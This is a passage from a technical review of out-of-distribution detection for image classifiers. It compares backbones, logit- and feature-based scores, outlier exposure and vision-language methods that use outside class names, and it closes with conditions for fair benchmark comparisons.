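| MAE | No | 66.56 | 65.48 | 63.76 |
| DINO | No | 87.31 | 90.02 | 87.18 |
| DINOv2 | No | 93.10 | 92.19 | 93.16 |
| DeiT | Yes | 85.53 | 84.16 | 82.93 |
| ViT | Yes | 92.51 | 92.71 | 95.18 |

The backbone affects AUROC far more than the score does here. On any one backbone, the three scores are within 2.9 points of each other, but the feature density's AUROC ranges from 63.76% to 95.18% across backbones. MAE and DINO have the same architecture and trained on the same ImageNet-1K images without labels, yet their AUROCs with the feature density differ by 23 points. Labels cannot explain that difference, so it must come from their training methods.

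MAE's results also vary greatly between test sets. With the feature density, its AUROC was 89.06% on Textures but 41.44% on iNaturalist. Reconstructing patches may favour features that describe local detail, which would help with close-ups of textures but be of little use for detecting new plants.

DINO beat DeiT with all three scores, although DeiT was trained on labels. Pretraining the backbone on labels therefore doesn't guarantee better detection on these test sets either. The labelled ViT beat DINOv2 by two points with the feature density, but about two thirds of that gap comes from ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O's images come from ImageNet-21K, which Ding and colleagues list as the ViT's labelled pretraining data. Without ImageNet-O, the ViT would average 96.5% and DINOv2 95.6%. The remaining gap could come from labels, training images or training recipe, because the two networks differ in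 all three.

Label-free methods are still worth developing, for example for medical images, which require experts to annotate. Ding and colleagues fitted the density to tissue images without tumours and treated images with tumours as OOD. AUROC was 89.38% with Uni, a self-supervised network trained on tissue images, and 61.29% with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The score used no tumour labels, but someone still had to select tumour-free images to fit the density.

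### What a classifier may discard

Classifiers can also discard information that would help detect new classes. For example, a network can learn to separate circles from squares by checking only for corners. It may then classify a triangle as a square with high confidence, because a triangle has corners. The number of corners would distinguish triangles from squares, but the network doesn't need it to separate circles from squares.

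Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* that a classifier's outputs and features depend on its ID training data and so cannot, in principle, establish whether an input is ID. They also noted that detecting unusual features is a different task from detecting unusual images, which is how OOD detection is usually defined.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to almost all current methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that feature-based detectors test whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and that logit-based detectors test whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. In their view, neither tests whether the image comes from a different distribution.

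In a small demonstration, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified 95% of the images correctly, but its features for dogs, the OOD class, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. A network that only has to separate cats from vehicles can do so with features that cats and dogs share.

A classifier with 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, has to learn much more than one with fewer classes. To measure how much its features miss, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from ImageNet and the OOD test set, then tested it on held-out images from both. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have the OOD examples. They treat any error the oracle still makes as one that no feature-based detector could avoid.

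On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error (one minus its AUROC) was more than 5% even with the largest DINOv2 network. This is not a strict limit for other detectors, because a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot. But in Lee and Kang's experiments, a neural network fitted on OOD features did only 0.2 points better than a linear function, so the linear limit may be close to the real one. An oracle can also succeed by recognising the source of the images, so a high AUROC does not prove that the features distinguish new classes from known ones.

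Much of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong features. Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for each OOD set, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Lee and Kang ran into the same problem when they fitted detectors on some OOD datasets and tested them on others. The features often contain enough information to find a particular new class, but a developer cannot know in advance which directions to use.

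Li and colleagues' evidence against logit-based scores starts with ID images that could have several correct labels, such as a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard. Classifiers are often unsure about such images. When they used only these images as ID, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. All the logit-based scores they tested were also close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures. This result is weaker evidence because many of those images show zebras, an ImageNet class, so some of the confident predictions may be correct.

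Their paper also replies to researchers who think existing methods can solve the problem:

- Combining features and logits, as ViM does, helped on Textures but gave no consistent gain on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.
- Averaging over many plausible sets of network weights measures uncertainty due to limited training data. That uncertainty shrinks as ID data grows, though new classes do not become any less likely.
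- Larger networks and more pretraining data improve results, but only slowly on ImageNet-OOD.
- Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 improved detection of most new classes but reduced the classifier's accuracy on images with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

The criticism also applies to label-free densities. In a one-dimensional example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true ID density is the same at −2 and 2, and ranking values by it gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model with its peak far to the left assigns higher density to lower values and gives an AUROC of 92.1%. If the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would be 7.9%. The best score therefore depends on where the OOD data lies, which can't be determined from the ID data alone.

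Li and colleagues give the example of an ID collection with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, in which dogs and cats are equally common. A density that tracks each breed's frequency gives every dog one hundredth the density of every cat. A density over just "dog" and "cat" would work better for detecting other animals. Labels help by showing which distinctions matter. Without them, the density's level of detail depends on its features.

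The two 2025 papers disagree about whether a better density model gives a better detector. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features and found that detection improved as the model fit ID features better. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to ResNet-50 features. As they replaced the measured covariance with a simpler one, the fit got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The findings can both be right because the papers used different density models and backbones, but a developer can't rely on the fit to ID data when choosing between detectors.

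Li and colleagues show that classifier-based detectors have no general guarantee, which agrees with the learning theory described earlier. They don't show that these detectors are useless on ImageNet, where many have AUROCs far above chance on clean test sets. Their strongest examples have only two or three ID classes, so the network can discard almost all the information in an image. The label-blindness theorem has a similar limitation. If supervised training removed everything unnecessary for its task, a circle-and-square classifier would keep only the class, and feature-based detectors would fail much more often than they do.

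### Adding images from outside

Li and colleagues would prefer methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. Detectors trained on example outliers already do this, but for the outliers they have seen. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which quantity each of these detectors would estimate with unlimited data and perfect training. (Bitterwolf also led the 2023 audit of contaminated test sets.)

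Let $p(x \mid \text{in})$ be the density of ID images and $p(x \mid \text{out})$ the density of the training outliers. A classifier trained only to separate the two groups learns

$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + \lambda\, p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of outliers to ID images. This probability increases with the density ratio $p(x \mid \text{in})/p(x \mid \text{out})$, so both rank images in the same order and have the same AUROC. If the outliers are uniform noise, $p(x \mid \text{out})$ is constant and the ranking is the same as for the ID density alone. A perfect pixel density is therefore equivalent to a perfect classifier for separating photographs from noise. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to separate known objects from unknown ones.

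Methods that also use ID labels combine this probability with the classifier's confidence. Write $m(x)$ for the highest class probability, assuming the image is ID, and $C$ for the number of classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive three scores:

$$s_1 = p(\text{in} \mid x), \qquad s_2 = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, m(x), \qquad s_3 = p(\text{in} \mid x)\left(m(x) - \tfrac{1}{C}\right) + \tfrac{1}{C}$$

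A network with an extra class for outliers gives $s_1$ if the detector uses one minus the probability of that class, and $s_2$ if it uses the highest probability among the ID classes. Outlier Exposure gives $s_3$. An energy score trained on outliers ranks images the way $s_1$ does. With 1,000 classes, $1/C$ is 0.001, so $s_2$ and $s_3$ are almost the same.

Suppose a dog of uncertain breed has a 0.90 probability of being ID and a highest class probability of 0.50. An unfamiliar object that strongly resembles one known class has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95. The first score, $s_1$, is the probability of being ID, so it ranks the dog higher. The second score multiplies the two probabilities, so it ranks the unfamiliar object higher, at 0.475 against 0.45. The first score is the best possible if future OOD images resemble the training outliers, but class confidence can help if they don't.

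Experiments on CIFAR-10 measure the benefits of labels and outliers separately, using general photographs from OpenImages as the outliers. The table gives FPR@95 in percent for two of the OOD test sets.

| Training information | Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID labels only | Softmax probability | 47.87 | 60.43 |
| Outliers only | $s_1$ | 6.21 | 83.79 |
| Both, in two separate networks | $s_3$ | 13.15 | 59.96 |
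| Both, in one shared network | $s_2$ | 8.56 | 58.80 |
| Both, by Outlier Exposure | $s_3$ | 9.58 | 54.05 |

Outliers helped much more than labels in detecting house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Labels helped more in detecting CIFAR-100 images, which look similar to CIFAR-10 images and show related classes. Testing on only one of these sets would have been misleading about which kind of information matters more.

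Methods trained with both class labels and outlier images performed similarly. Averaged over five combinations of ID data and outliers, their FPR@95 ranged from 18.4% to 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier. Comparing Outlier Exposure with a softmax score therefore mainly measures the value of outlier images, not of a new way to use a classifier.

The usefulness of the outliers depends on which images the detector will be given. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an outside class. It then recognised bottles and cans as outside classes but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Collecting outliers that cover everything outside ImageNet is much harder than collecting ones that cover everything near two classes.

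Detectors can be trained on generated outliers instead of extra photographs. Vernekar and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on labelled digits and used it to generate images just outside the range of normal digits. They then trained a classifier with these images as an extra class. On handwritten letters, its FPR@95 was 1.6%, compared with 31.2% for the Mahalanobis score. Both detectors used the same digit labels and no outside images, so this comparison is closer to equal label access than most tests with outliers. But outliers are easier to generate for simple digits than for 1,000 classes of photographs.

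### Adding names from outside

A developer using a vision-language model such as CLIP can describe possible OOD classes in words instead of collecting photographs of them, because the model compares images with class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these models on the 655 OOD images they found in ImageNet's validation set.

They used a score called NegLabel. If $\text{sim}(x, n)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and name $n$, the score is

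$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{n \in \text{ID}} e^{\text{sim}(x,n)/0.01}}{\sum_{n \in \text{ID}} e^{\text{sim}(x,n)/0.01} + \sum_{n \in \text{outside}} e^{\text{sim}(x,n)/0.01}}$$

The small divisor makes the score very sensitive to the closest names. Suppose a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "lynx" and 0.32 to "black-footed cat". If the list includes "lynx" but not "black-footed cat", and every other name is far less similar, the score is close to 1 and the detector accepts the image. Adding "black-footed cat" to the outside names lowers the score to $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$.

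Every test used the same models and the same 1,000 ID names. The tests differed only in the source of the outside names, except that the method with generated outlier categories also adds a penalty term to the score.

| Outside names | Mean FPR@95 over eight models (%) |
|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores for each model | 77.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet terms far from the ID names | 74.6 |
| 500 generated outlier categories | 70.2 |
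| About 19,600 generated near-siblings of the ID classes | 58.6 |
| The 522 true names of the OOD classes | 13.8 |

WordNet names helped little because the method selects terms that are unlike every ID class, while many of the OOD images show close relatives of ID classes. For two of the eight models, using WordNet names gave worse results than using no outside names. To get closer names, Rozumnyi and colleagues used a GPT model to generate 20 similar classes for each ID class and removed any that were themselves ID classes. The generated names lowered the mean FPR@95 by 16 points compared with the WordNet names. Adding the WordNet names to the generated ones made almost no difference on this set, though it helped on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

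The 13.8% was obtained with a list that contains the answers, so it is not the result of a usable detector. It does show that the models' features usually separate the OOD images from the ID classes once the right names are available. The claim that features lack the information needed for OOD detection may be true of a classifier with a few classes, but for these vision-language models, the larger problem was finding the right names.

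The generated names may have had a small advantage on this benchmark. Annotators saw a description by GPT-5.4 when they chose the true name of each OOD image, so the benchmark and the generated list may favour similar terms. The WordNet method also had an advantage, because Rozumnyi and colleagues used 5,000 terms after finding that this number did better than the default of 10,000 for seven of the eight models on these same images. The generated names still performed better by a wide margin.

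The best vision-language model had an FPR@95 of 51.3% with generated outside names and 71.8% without them. The best supervised classifier, whose detector received no outside names, had 64.4%. These figures support using outside names, but they do not show that vision-language models are better detectors when label access is equal.

Names also work only if the model has learned to connect them with the right images. Yang and colleagues tested CLIPN, a variant of CLIP that also learns to recognise when a name does not match an image. The best of its three scores had an AUROC of 81.1% on car models and 84.9% on food, both higher than the supervised softmax score's, but only 58.7% on facial expressions. Names of car models were common in its training captions, but words such as "angry" were used for many things besides faces, including a fist. A "zero-shot" model needs no labelled images of the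 ID classes for the task, but it may have learned from many captioned images of them.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To test whether one score is better than another, a researcher should compute both on the same backbone. A new density on DINOv2 and an old softmax score on a ResNet-50 use backbones that differ in architecture, pretraining images and training method. The backbone changed the feature density's AUROC by as much as 31 points, so a gap between these two detectors could be largely due to their backbones. The test should also use more than one shared backbone, because the ranking of ViM and the class-conditional density reversed when the backbone changed.

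Detectors being compared should also have the same access to labels. On the supervised ViT, the feature density and the nearest-neighbour score both use only the features, so the density's 2.7-point lead is a fair result for that backbone. ViM and the class-conditional density both use the features and the classifier's last layer. Comparing ViM with the plain feature density measures the combined effect of a different score and more label information, but it cannot separate the two.

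A researcher who wants to measure how much labels help has to change only the labels. For the backbone, this means training the same architecture on the same images, once with labels and once without. Scoring each backbone's features with both a class-free and a class-conditional density would then show how much labels help in training the backbone and in computing the score. On the backbone trained without labels, the class-conditional density would need a classifier trained on the fixed features. The comparisons by Ding and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of labels on the score, but their supervised and self-supervised backbones also differ in training data or method.

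A hospital choosing a system can use whatever labels it already has. It can reasonably compare a label-free detector with one that requires 10,000 expert annotations, provided that the report states the cost of those annotations. To help with this choice, a table should group results by label access and include the best detector at each level.

If one detector uses OOD images to choose its settings, the others should also have access to the same images and a similar number of attempts. Ding and colleagues chose the number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour score from ten values, and they note that finding the best one requires a calibration dataset. Their density has no such detection setting, though its network size and training time are also choices. The same rule applies to prompts and lists of outside names.

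Finally, both detectors need the same definition of OOD, and they must be able to apply it with the information they have. A pixel density cannot learn that a green circle is ID under shape labels and OOD under colour labels. A benchmark can still test it against either set of labels, because a user may need to know how often it will be wrong. But those errors do not show that the density is a poor model of the training images. Testing that requires images that are OOD under both sets of labels, such as green triangles.
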